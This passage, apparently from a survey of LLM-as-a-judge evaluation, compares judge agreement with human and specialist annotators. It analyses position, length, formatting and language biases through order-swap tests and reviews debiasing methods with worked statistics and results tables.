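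A real judge makes mistakes, probably more of them on close pairs, so its score will fall further. Accuracy on human preferences should therefore be reported with the rate at which people agree with each other on the same pairs. A score of 65% could be close to the best possible on one set and poor on another. On sets like JudgeBench and LLMBar, where one answer is right by construction, the best possible score is close to 100%, so a score of 65% means the judge fails on about a third of the pairs.

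It is hard to tell whether judges have improved over time for the same reason. As chatbots improve, fewer pairs contain one plainly bad answer. The six models in MT-Bench included LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained to follow instructions and often gave repetitive or irrelevant answers. A newer judge could easily agree with people less often on pairs from today's models than GPT-4 did on the MT-Bench pairs.

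### Specialists as voters

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, tested whether LLM judges agree as closely with specialists. They recruited ten registered dietitians, with almost ten years of experience on average, and ten clinical psychologists, with about fifteen. For each field, they wrote 25 instructions a client might give, on topics such as managing a disease through diet or coping with anxiety. The specialists and the LLM judges then chose between two answers to each instruction.

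The judges agreed with the dietitians on 68% of overall preferences and with the psychologists on 64%, which is four and eight points below the forced-choice estimate of 72% for MT-Bench. That estimate is a fairer comparison than GPT-4's 85%, because the judge's verdict here was whichever answer it gave the higher probability, which always produces a winner.

Whether even that gap reflects a lack of expertise depends on how often two dietitians, or two psychologists, would agree on the same pairs. If two psychologists would agree on 70% of them, a judge at 64% is close to matching a psychologist, but if they would agree on 90%, the judge is missing something psychologists find obvious. With only 25 instructions in each field, the four-point difference between the fields could easily be chance.

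Szymanski and colleagues also asked about particular aspects of the answers, such as accuracy, clarity and personalisation. Agreement varied by aspect, much as it does across quality dimensions in summaries. A single agreement figure for overall preference can hide an aspect on which a specialist would not trust the judge at all.

OpenAI's GDPval extends the use of specialists to many occupations. Professionals compare pieces of work from their own field, such as reports and spreadsheets, without being told whether a person or a model produced each one. OpenAI built an automated grader to predict their choices, but considers it less reliable than the professionals and not a replacement for them.

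### Matching a majority and matching a person

GPT-4 agreed with the MT-Bench voters slightly more often than the voters agreed with each other (85% against 81%). Noisy human labels make this possible, which Zheng and colleagues illustrate with three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, so human agreement is 33%. A judge that answers A agrees with two of the three people, or 67%.

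The judge has an advantage here because it sides with the more popular answer, and not every person does. The advantage is much larger when researchers compare the judge with the majority instead of with individuals. For example, in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) had language models write arguments for a ban on single-use plastics and asked 288 people, recruited online, which of two arguments was more persuasive. Each person saw 10 of the 50 pairs and had to choose one argument from each, so every pair received about 58 votes.

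GPT-5-mini matched the majority on 72.0% of the pairs, while two participants agreed with each other 56.0% of the time. The judge was compared with a group and each participant with one other individual, so the 16-point difference does not show that the judge was better than a person by that amount.

To put them on the same footing, let q be the share of people who prefer the more popular argument in a pair. One person matches the majority with probability q. Two people agree if both pick the popular argument or both pick the other one:

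$$P(\text{two people agree}) = q^2 + (1 - q)^2$$

If this is 0.56 and every pair splits the same way, q is about 0.67. A typical participant would then match the majority on 67% of pairs, even though they agree with another participant on only 56%. (If some pairs split more evenly than others, the average q is lower, so 67% is the most it could be.)

GPT-5-mini, the judge, matched the majority on 36 of 50 pairs, or 72%. That should be compared with something like 67% for a person, which reduces the judge's lead from 16 points to about 5. Fifty pairs are too few to establish a lead that small, because the 95% interval around 72% is roughly 12 points either way.

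A majority vote is easier to predict than one person's choice because it removes most individual differences. When 67 people in 100 prefer one argument, a judge can match the majority every time, but it can match a randomly chosen person at most 67% of the time. The majority is the better comparison for finding out which of two chatbots most people will like. To find out what a particular user will like, it is better to compare the judge with individuals, though agreement is likely to be much lower.

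Zheng and colleagues also calculated agreement with the majority on MT-Bench. Excluding ties, GPT-4 matched the majority on 85% of first questions, and individual voters matched it on 90%. This comparison is biased towards the voters because each voter's own vote counted towards the majority, which makes a considerable difference with only two or three votes on a question.

### The alternative annotator test

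Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a procedure that avoids both problems. It measures the judge and each person against the same group, and that group never includes the person being measured. It needs at least three annotators (people who label the data) and usually 50 to 100 labelled items. It works like this:

1. Set one annotator aside.
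2. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same answer as the judge, and the share who gave the same answer as the annotator set aside.
3. Count how often the judge's share is at least as high as the annotator's. This is the judge's advantage probability. Count how often the annotator's share is at least as high as the judge's. If the two shares are equal, the item counts for both.
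4. Test whether the judge's probability is significantly greater than the annotator's minus an allowance, ε.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance is there because a language-model judge costs less than a person, so a researcher might accept a slightly worse one. Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more.

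They also prove that the ideal judge under this test always gives the majority answer and has an advantage probability of 1. The test therefore rewards a judge for capturing what a group has in common, but not for reproducing the group's disagreements.

Bamberger and colleagues calculated the advantage probability for GPT-5-mini on the persuasive arguments and found 0.841. With two options and many voters, the meaning of this number is easy to work out. When the judge sides with the majority, it does at least as well as every participant. When it sides with the minority, it does at least as well only as the people who made the same choice. If m is the average size of that minority, then

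$$0.72 + 0.28\,m = 0.841$$

which makes m about 0.43. On the pairs where the judge went against the majority, people were split about 57 to 43. GPT-5-mini's errors were therefore mostly on pairs that people found hard to decide, which is better news than the 72% alone.

However, an advantage probability of 0.841 is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that flipped a coin would score at least 0.66 on these data. It would side with the majority half the time and get credit from the minority the other half. The figure is only meaningful when compared with the corresponding figure for people, so the test compares the two.

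On MT-Bench, the test gives a less favourable result than Zheng and colleagues' comparison. Calderon and colleagues used 120 comparisons by three of the expert voters, with ties allowed. The experts agreed with each other 66% of the time. GPT-4o, the best of six judges, matched the majority on 68% and had an advantage probability of 0.77. Yet none of the six judges won against any of the three experts, even with the allowance of 0.2.

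This doesn't show that GPT-4o was worse than the experts, because each comparison had only about two votes, and setting one expert aside usually left a single vote to measure against. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that when annotators disagree a lot, it is hard to establish with this test that a judge is good enough. The results were also sensitive to small changes. In repeated samples of 100 comparisons, asking GPT-4o to reason before answering lowered its agreement with the majority from 69% to 65% but raised its average share of wins against the experts from 16% to 40%.

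### Recent judges on preference data

The original test also requires the same few people to label every item, which rules out most large preference collections, where thousands of people each contribute a handful of votes. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares agreement within the two panels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. It repeats the draw hundreds of times with resampled items to account for chance. The judge passes only if the data show with statistical confidence that the mixed panel's disagreement is less than 10% above the all-human panel's. Failing to find a significant drop in agreement isn't enough.

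Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. When prompted to reason first, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations. With the best of up to five prompting methods for each judge, they passed in 95. The dataset mattered more than the prompt. These are the mixed panels' alphas for some of the judges on two of the text datasets. MultiPref contains people's preferences between model responses, and the other dataset is about persuasion.

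| Panel | MultiPref | Persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three people | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Two people and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Two people and Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Two people and GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Two people and Qwen3-14B | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Two people and Gemma 3 12B | 0.25 | 0.17 |

A mixed panel still contains two people, which dilutes the judge's effect. Of the three pairings in the panel, two involve the judge and one doesn't. If alpha is roughly the average over the pairings, then on MultiPref, Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement with a single person was about 0.36, compared with 0.28 between two people. On persuasion it was about −0.07, slightly worse than chance. No judge passed on the persuasion data, although people agreed with each other there slightly more than they did on MultiPref. (Some of the shortfall may come from judges using the labels in different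 proportions from people, since alpha depends on that too.)

An alpha of 0.28 also shows how little people agree about chatbot answers. For an even two-way choice, it would mean that two people pick the same answer 64% of the time. Alpha was even lower for the other kinds of generated output, at 0.12 on two sets of image preferences and 0.04 on a set of video preferences.

When people agree this little, passing the test is almost no evidence that a judge could replace one of them. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, because adding a random voter to a nearly random panel changes very little. They recommend using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. The participants in the plastics study had an alpha of 0.118, so by that standard they agreed too little for the test to show whether GPT-5-mini could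 replace one of them.

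## Controlled tests of order, length and formatting

Human labels are of little use for testing a judge when people barely agree with each other. A controlled test doesn't need these labels, because the researcher changes something unrelated to quality, such as the order of the two texts, and checks whether the verdict changes.

### What an order flip proves

If a judge prefers summary X in one order and summary Y in the other, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. This holds whichever summary is better, so researchers can count these errors without asking anyone to read the summaries.

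The flip rate also limits how accurate the judge can be. Half of the verdicts on flipped pairs are right, so a judge with a flip rate of f has an accuracy between f/2 and 1 − f/2 over both orders. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured a 53% flip rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. If the model flips equally often on the pairs where people have a preference, its accuracy is between 26.5% and 73.5%.

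By the same calculation, a judge that never flips could have any accuracy from 0% to 100%, so a low flip rate is little evidence of accuracy. For example, a judge that always picks the longer text never flips, and neither does one that always picks the worse text.

### Flip rate and net slot preference

Researchers often report position bias as a net preference, meaning how far the first slot's share of wins is from one half. Because flips in opposite directions cancel out in that share, it can rank judges in the opposite order from the flip rate. Suppose two judges each see 100 pairs in both orders:

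| | Judge A | Judge B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same text both times | 70 pairs | 90 pairs |
| First slot both times | 15 pairs | 10 pairs |
| Second slot both times | 15 pairs | 0 pairs |
| First slot's share of the 200 verdicts | 50% | 55% |
| Flip rate | 30% | 10% |
| Highest possible accuracy | 85% | 95% |

Judge A looks unbiased by its net preference, but it flips three times as often as judge B.

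In one set-up that Zarei and colleagues tested, GPT-OSS-120b chose the first slot in both orders on 11.3% of pairs and the second slot in both orders on 12.3%. It therefore chose the first slot in 49.5% of its verdicts, although swapping the order changed which answer it preferred on almost a quarter of the pairs.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports both measures for 17 judges on MT-Bench. Minimax M2.7 had a net preference of only 2 points but a flip rate of 18.1%. Qwen 3 8B's net preference of 19.2 points would require flips on at least 38% of pairs if every verdict named a winner, yet its reported flip rate was 18.9%. The judges could declare ties, and a tie lowers the first slot's share even if the judge has no position bias, so the net figures may be too high.

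### Flips caused by chance

A judge that sometimes gives different answers to the same prompt will flip on some pairs by chance, so not every flip comes from position bias.

If a judge picks one of the texts with probability p each time, regardless of order, it names different winners in the two orders with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. Chance alone therefore can't explain a flip rate above 50%. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) use this limit to interpret the flip rates of four families of open models. Gemma 2 flipped on 78.8% of pairs and Yi 1.5 on 53.4%, so both must have been following position to some extent. A judge that ignored the texts completely would have to pick the first slot about 88% of the time to flip as often as Gemma 2. Llama 3.1, at 47.3%, and Qwen 2.5, at 42.1%, were below the limit, so we can't tell from their flip rates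 alone whether the flips came from chance or bias.

The direction of the flips can help with such cases. Under the same model of chance, a judge is equally likely to pick the first slot both times or the second slot both times. In swap tests on SummEval reported in *BayesJudge*, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second slot both times on 794 pairs and the first slot both times on just one, which is clearly position bias. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much more balanced, with 68 and 38 pairs respectively.

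Researchers can also test for position bias by showing the judge two copies of the same text. If ties are allowed, any answer except a tie is an error. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 such comparisons. Qwen3.5-9B declared a tie in 99.6% of them and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 95.8%, but Nemotron 3 Nano did so in only 42.3% and strongly favoured the first slot in the rest. Passing this test doesn't rule out position bias on other pairs. When they showed the judges 500 pairs in both orders, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash leaned towards the second slot, while Nemotron leaned towards the first.

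### Length and position in summaries of science articles

Zarei and colleagues tested length and order. They used 200 science articles that the Guardian published between July and October 2025, recent enough that the models had probably not seen them in training. Four open models, GPT-OSS-120b, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-235B, summarised every article. Four judges then compared every pair of summaries in both orders and had to pick a preferred summary each time, which gave 2,400 verdicts per judge for each version of the prompt.

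In the first round, the judges compared the models' first drafts, and the longer summary won about 74% of the time. Zarei and colleagues then required each summary to be a tenth of the article's length, give or take 10%. A program counted the words in each draft and sent it back to the model until the length was within that range, which all but 4 of the 800 summaries reached. The average difference in length between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one, and the longer summary won about 57% of the time.

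This is strong evidence that length, or something that comes with it, influenced the verdicts, but weaker evidence of verbosity bias, because the longer drafts may also have been better. GLM-4.5-Air's typical first draft had only 23% of the words requested, so it probably left out a lot, and half of all pairs included one of its summaries. A judge that preferred the longer summary in those pairs may have been right. Adding words without adding information, as MM-JudgeBias does, is a cleaner test of verbosity bias.

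With length fixed, Zarei and colleagues measured position bias using two prompts. One put the article before the two summaries and the other put it after them. This table gives the share of pairs, in per cent, on which each judge picked the same slot in both orders:

| Judge | Article before: first slot | Article before: second slot | Article after: first slot | Article after: second slot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
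| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7 | 17.3 | 10.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 40.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 12.3 |

Adding the two slots together gives flip rates from 24% to 53%. In seven of the eight cases, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, which is the first summary when the article comes before them and the second when it comes after. The exception is GPT-4o-mini with the article before the summaries. When the article moved from before the summaries to after them, DeepSeek-V3.1 went from favouring the first slot by 52 to 1 to favouring the second by more than 3 to 1, so a researcher who tested only one layout would have been wrong about the direction of its bias in the other.

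Zarei and colleagues also repeated identical prompts three times for 50 of the articles, which gives an estimate of how many flips were due to chance. If order made no difference, swapping the summaries would change which one the model preferred about as often as asking again. With the article after the summaries, asking again changed 1.6% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, while swapping changed its preferred summary on 45.9% of pairs. Almost all of its flips therefore came from position. For GPT-OSS-120b the figures were 14.9% and 23.7%, so more than half of its flips could be due to chance, which would also explain why they split so evenly between the slots.

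Judges' preferences rarely formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) when flips were excluded. Zarei and colleagues looked at sets of three summaries for which a judge had picked the same winner in both orders on all three pairs, and found cycles in at most 1.7% of them. Few sets qualified, though, and the judge with the fewest had only 117 of 800. People might also disagree with a ranking that has no cycles.

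### Allowing "Equal" and asking for reflection

Forcing a judge to choose between two similar summaries may make it rely on position, so Zarei and colleagues allowed it to answer "Equal". On its own, this didn't help much, and order disagreement rose in six of the eight cases. Order disagreement includes both flips and pairs on which the judge answers "Equal" in one order but names a winner in the other.

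With the article before the summaries, for example, GPT-5-mini's flip rate fell from 27.1% to 12.8%, but it now switched between "Equal" and a winner on another 26.4% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never answered "Equal", yet offering the option raised its order disagreement from 53.2% to 69.8% with the same layout. The new wording seems to have strengthened its preference for the first slot.

A longer procedure worked better. The judge first wrote an assessment of each summary separately, a step the paper calls reflection, and then compared the two on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. It could answer "Equal" on each criterion. In all eight cases, order disagreement was 44% to 65% lower than when the judge used the same four criteria without reflection or "Equal".

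That baseline makes the procedure look better than it is for some judges. With the article after the summaries, GPT-4o-mini's disagreement fell from 82.2% to 36.4%, but it had been only 45.9% when the judge simply picked the summary it preferred overall. With the article before them, the long procedure gave more disagreement than that simple question, 36.0% against 28.0%. In the other seven cases it gave less. (The comparison is rough, because one figure is for overall preference and the other is pooled over four criteria.)

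Much of the improvement came from ties. Under the long procedure, the judges answered "Equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and named the same winner in both on only 9% to 29%. A judge that always answered "Equal" would have no order disagreement but would be useless. When GPT-4o-mini named a winner in both orders, it picked the same slot, and therefore a different summary, 42% of the time with one layout and 51% with the other, so these verdicts were still close to worthless. DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120b did so only 7% to 21% of the time. Zarei and colleagues collected no human labels, so they could not check whether people would also have called the "Equal" summaries equal.

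The judges disagreed with themselves most on informativeness, with a median of 42.7%, and least on fluency, with 4.0%. The fluency rate was low because they usually called the summaries equally fluent in both orders. That may well be correct for summaries by modern models, but it doesn't show that the judges were good at judging fluency.

### Position bias and the quality gap

In an earlier paper, also called *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied what increases or reduces position bias. They collected over 150,000 evaluations from 15 judges of answers to MT-Bench questions and DevBench software design tasks. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gave the same verdict in both orders on 82% of pairs, and Claude 3 Haiku did so on 57%. On DevBench, Claude 3 Haiku's rate was only 23%.

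They also asked some questions three times in the same order. Most judges gave the same answer more than 85% of the time, and the best more than 95%, so chance explains only a small part of the inconsistency. GPT-4's bias changed direction between benchmarks, leaning very slightly towards the second slot on MT-Bench and towards the first on DevBench.

Answer length had little effect on position bias, but the difference in quality between answers had a large effect. Judges were most consistent when one model's answers were much better than the other's and least consistent when the two were about equally good.

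Part of this relationship follows from the way Shi and colleagues measured quality. They used the judges' own verdicts to calculate how often one model beat the other, counted each inconsistent pair as half a win for each model, and took the win rate's distance from 50% as the quality gap. If a judge flips on 80% of pairs, those pairs add 40 points to each model's win rate. Even if one model wins all the remaining pairs, its win rate is 60% and the gap is only 10 points. A judge that flips often will therefore always seem to be comparing answers of similar quality.

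Norman and colleagues' results support the same conclusion without this problem. The average flip rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, where it is often hard to tell which answer is correct. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, it fell to about 2%, and these two judges identified the correct answer about 96% of the time. Flips seem to be common when the judge can't tell which answer is better, which depends on the judge as well as on the answers.

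Zarei and colleagues found that flipped pairs scored hardly higher for similarity in meaning than the others (0.876 against 0.868). This doesn't necessarily conflict with the result above, because their summaries were all the same length and covered the same article, so similarity could vary little. Two summaries can also be very similar in meaning and still differ in quality, for instance if one gets a number wrong.

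### Formatting and language

Testing for style bias requires two texts that differ only in formatting. *SteerRM* (2026), a study of reward models, describes having a language model write an answer with headings, bullet points and bold type, then remove the formatting without changing the words. If the researcher shows a judge the two versions in both orders, any consistent preference must come from the formatting.

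Small details can make such a test unreliable. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), judges chose between a plain answer and the same answer with a bullet point added at the start. The measured style bias depended on the answer's length. The test also showed the answers in only one order, so a judge's preference for the first or second position could be mistaken for a preference about bullet points.

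Even in a well-controlled test, a judge's preference for formatting is harder to interpret than a verdict that changes with the order of the answers, because formatting can make an answer easier to read, while order has no bearing on quality. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 votes from a French website similar to Chatbot Arena. An increase of one standard deviation in the use of bold type went with 19% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for which model wrote the answer and for other formatting. Answers with more bold type may also have been better in other ways, so this doesn't prove that bold type wins votes. But if people do like it, a judge that also favours it will agree with them more often. A judge's preference for formatting counts as bias only if it is stronger than people's, which is why *Judging the Judges* (2026) also had people compare some of its formatted and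 plain answers.

An answer's language is easier to classify as irrelevant, at least when the question has one correct answer. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used 11,478 multiple-choice questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages. Seven judges, prompted to ignore language, chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in another language.

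Zhou, Luo and colleagues compared each judge's accuracy when the correct answer was in English with its accuracy when the correct answer was in the other language. A judge that scored 90% in the first case and 70% in the second would be right or wrong on at least 20% of questions depending only on which option was in English. For questions in English, most judges were more accurate when the correct answer was in English. For questions in other languages, the results varied. Aya-Expanse-32B still nearly always favoured English, while M-Prometheus-14B nearly always favoured the other language.

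One possible explanation is that judges prefer predictable text, meaning text with low perplexity, and English is the most predictable language for most models. But perplexity explained only part of the preference. Among pairs of answers with the same difference in perplexity, M-Prometheus-14B's choices still depended on the answers' languages, especially when one answer was in Yoruba.

### Judges that rarely flip

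Norman and colleagues also compared the judges' verdicts with labels. On JudgeBench, judges that flipped less were more accurate, with a correlation of about −0.9 between flip rate and accuracy across the 17 judges. Qwen 3 8B flipped on 36.7% of pairs and was right on 64.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on 2.0% and was right on 96.4%. A low flip rate doesn't prove that a particular judge is accurate, but it is a good sign on questions with a correct answer.

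Position bias matters much less on MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences. Minimax M2.7 flipped on 18.1% of pairs and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 3.5%, but they agreed with the voters almost equally often, on 82.8% and 84.9% of the pairs where the voters had a preference. Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with the voters on about 15% of those pairs, and because it flipped so rarely, removing its position bias completely could reduce that by less than two points.

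## Trials of debiasing methods scored against human labels

*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported an early trial of debiasing that checked the corrected verdicts against people's. The trial used 80 questions, each answered by ChatGPT and by Vicuna-13B, a small open chatbot. Three of the researchers independently marked each pair of answers as a win, a loss or a tie, and the majority view became the human label. GPT-4 and ChatGPT judged the same pairs by scoring each answer from 1 to 10.

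The prompt included an instruction not to let the order of the answers affect the judgment. Swapping the answers still changed GPT-4's verdict on 37 of the 80 pairs and ChatGPT's on 66. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second.

Wang and colleagues made three changes. The usual prompt asked for the scores first and an explanation afterwards, when it could no longer influence them, so they asked for the explanation first. They also sampled several responses and averaged the scores. Finally, they split the samples between the two orders, which is swap-and-average with scores in place of probabilities. This is how often each version gave the same verdict as the human label, in per cent, with ties allowed:

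| Method | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores first | 52.7 | 44.4 |
| Explanation first | 56.5 | 52.6 |
| Explanation first, average of three samples | 58.7 | 53.2 |
| Explanation first, average of six samples | 60.9 | 55.6 |
| Explanation first, average of three samples in each order | 62.5 | 58.8 |

The last two rows use the same number of samples, so the difference between them shows the effect of swapping alone. Swapping added 1.6 points for GPT-4 and 3.2 for ChatGPT, out of total gains of about 10 and 14 points. Most of the improvement came from having the judge explain first and from averaging. On 80 questions, 1.6 points is little more than one question.

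But explaining first and averaging three samples may have worked partly by reducing position bias. In the 2024 version of the paper, Wang and colleagues report that these two steps cut the share of pairs on which ChatGPT's verdict depended on the order of the answers from 82.5% to 35.0%, before any swapping.

They also had people decide the 20% of pairs (16 of 80) on which the judge's six verdicts varied most. Agreement rose to 73.8% for GPT-4 and 71.3% for ChatGPT, close to the 71.7% that the human raters averaged against their own majority. These figures overstate the method's benefit, because the same three people had apparently supplied the answer key, so those 16 pairs automatically counted as correct. GPT-4's score rose by nine pairs, so it had been wrong on nine of the 16 most variable pairs, compared with 21 of the other 64. Variation in a judge's verdicts is therefore a sign of error,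 but it does not identify every error.

### The main methods

Later trials added several other corrections. This table lists the main ones, leaving out threshold correction, which the SummEval experiment used:

| Method | What it does | Calls to the judge per pair | Uses human labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swap-and-average | Averages the judge's scores or probabilities over both orders | 2 | No |
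| Swap-and-tie | Records a tie if the two orders give different verdicts | 2 | No |
| Reasoning first | Asks for an analysis before the verdict | 1 | No |
| Rubric | Has the judge score a list of criteria before the verdict | 1 | No |
| Interleaving (PORTIA) | Shows the two answers in alternating pieces | 2 to 4 | No |
| Learned position map (CalibraEval) | Converts the judge's probability using a curve learned from swapped prompts | 3 while learning, then 1 | No |
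| Length control | Estimates how much length affects the verdicts and subtracts it | 1 | No |
| Calibration on human labels (CaLLM) | Learns from human choices where the judge's probability is wrong | 1 | Yes |

Telling the judge to be fair is the simplest method, but the table omits it because it doesn't work reliably. In *CalibraEval*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2024) added an instruction to ignore position, length and option letters, then measured how consistent the verdicts were when the answers or letters were swapped. Averaged over three test sets, the instruction made five of six judges less consistent. For Qwen-14B, the kappa between verdicts on the different arrangements fell from 0.29 to 0.16.

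There is better evidence for having models reason before they answer. According to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), models that first generate a long chain of reasoning perform almost equally well wherever the relevant information appears in the prompt. Models with fewer than 32 billion parameters generally have the worst position bias. The same study found that balancing the option letters in worked examples, so that each letter is correct equally often, may increase position bias in models with under a trillion parameters. These results concern the position of answer options and pieces of information, so they may not fully apply to judges that compare two long texts.

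Reasoning first also leaves little for threshold correction or averaging to work with, because it tends to push the verdict's probability close to 1.

### Interleaving the answers

PORTIA, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Split and Merge*, developed, tries to remove position bias by giving neither answer a position of its own. It works like this:

1. Cut each answer into three pieces of similar length, at the ends of sentences.
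2. Show the judge the pieces alternately: the first piece of X, the first piece of Y, the second piece of X, and so on.
3. Ask again with Y's pieces leading. If the two verdicts match, keep the verdict.
4. If they don't, try other places to cut, choose the ones that give matching pieces the most words in common, and ask again in both orders.
5. If the verdicts still conflict, return no verdict.

With prompts that asked directly for the better answer, PORTIA raised the share of consistent verdicts from 93.4% to 97.0% for GPT-4 and from 28.3% to 83.3% for Claude 2. The second attempt in step 4 inflates such figures. A judge picking winners at random would be consistent on half the pairs after one attempt and on three quarters after two.

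Li, Wang and colleagues also had five experts compare answers by GPT-3.5 and Claude to 80 questions, and took the majority view as the label. The table shows the judges' agreement with it, in per cent:

| Judge | Before | With PORTIA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 60.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.0 | 63.8 |
| Qwen | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| ChatGLM2 | 16.3 | 17.5 |
| Claude 2 | 6.3 | 47.5 |

Claude 2's 6.3% agreement is five questions out of 80, far worse than guessing, probably because a verdict that changed with the order of the answers counted as a disagreement. If so, much of its 41-point gain comes from giving consistent verdicts on pairs that had previously counted as misses automatically. GPT-4's gain is four questions.

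### Learned position maps

A judge that seems to favour the first answer might instead favour the letter A, which usually labels that answer. CalibraEval corrects for both biases. It presents each pair to the judge in three ways: normally, with B listed before A but each text keeping its letter, and with the texts swapped but the letters in their usual order. The judge's probabilities of answering "A" in these prompts are $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$, respectively. An unbiased judge would have $s_1 = s_0$, because A is the same text in the first two prompts, and $s_2 = 1 - s_0$, because A is the other text in the third.

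CalibraEval then looks for a function g that brings the judge's probabilities as close to this pattern as possible. It minimises the sum, over all pairs, of

$$[g(s_0) + g(s_2) - 1]^2 + [g(s_0) - g(s_1)]^2 - \lambda\,[g(s_0) - g(s_2)]^2$$

The last term is needed because a function that turned every probability into 0.5 would satisfy the first two perfectly. Li, Chu and colleagues also require g to preserve order, so a higher raw probability never becomes a lower corrected one.

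This requirement means that the corrected verdict is "A" whenever the raw probability is above a single threshold. For picking a winner, CalibraEval is therefore threshold correction with a different way of choosing the threshold, and it also can't correct a bias that varies from pair to pair.

The gains are about what one would expect from that. These are accuracies in per cent, without human ties, before and after CalibraEval:

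| Judge | RewardBench | MT-Bench | Preference Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.8 → 68.1 | 67.1 → 70.6 | 83.4 → 84.0 |
| Qwen-14B | 63.1 → 64.3 | 65.6 → 68.6 | 80.7 → 83.9 |
| ChatGPT | 65.3 → 67.1 | 72.7 → 73.0 | 85.6 → 86.0 |

CalibraEval gained an average of 1.8 points across nine cases. PriDe, an older method that divides each answer letter's probability by an estimate of the judge's overall bias toward that letter, gained an average of 1.0 point in the same cases. Qwen-72B, a stronger judge, started at 87.2% on RewardBench and gained less than a point from CalibraEval.

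### Five judges and a combined method

All of these trials used judges from 2023 and 2024. *Judging the Judges*, the 2026 paper by Soumik, compares nine methods, counting an uncorrected baseline, on five somewhat newer models. The main test used 400 MT-Bench comparisons, on 24% of which the human label was a tie. The combined method has the judge reason step by step and score five criteria in one response, does this in both orders, and records a tie if the verdicts conflict. These are the agreement rates in per cent:

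| Judge | Baseline | Swap-and-tie | Rubric | Reasoning first | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |

The combined method raised agreement with human labels for three judges and barely changed it for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest agreement, at about a fifteenth of the cost of Claude Sonnet 4 with the same method. But its 1.5-point lead over Claude and Llama is well within the margin of error.

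The paper is inconsistent about how many of these gains are statistically secure. With five judges and four methods there are 20 comparisons with the baseline, so about one would pass the usual 5% test by luck even if nothing worked. Soumik uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, under which the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. The answer depends on which p-values go in:

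| Gain over baseline | p-value, regression | p-value, McNemar's test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude, combined | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| Flash, combined | below 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Claude, reasoning first | 0.0009 | 0.004 |
| Flash, swap-and-tie | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Llama, combined | 0.011 | 0.045 |

The third p-value has to be below 0.05/18, or 0.0028. Claude's gain from reasoning before judging meets that threshold with the regression but not with McNemar's test, which uses only the comparisons where exactly one of the two methods is right. Three gains therefore survive by one analysis and two by the other, and the paper gives both counts in different places. Both analyses treat the 400 comparisons as independent, although MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so the true p-values are probably somewhat larger. The combined method's gains for Claude and Flash look reliable, and the other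 three are less certain.

### What the combined method changed

Soumik's own bias measurements don't support the idea that the combined method made the judges more accurate by removing biases.

To measure position bias, Soumik showed each judge two identical answers and subtracted the share of verdicts for the second slot from the share for the first. The result was at most 0.04 for every judge, so there was almost nothing to remove. (The judges did still change some verdicts on real pairs when the order changed.)

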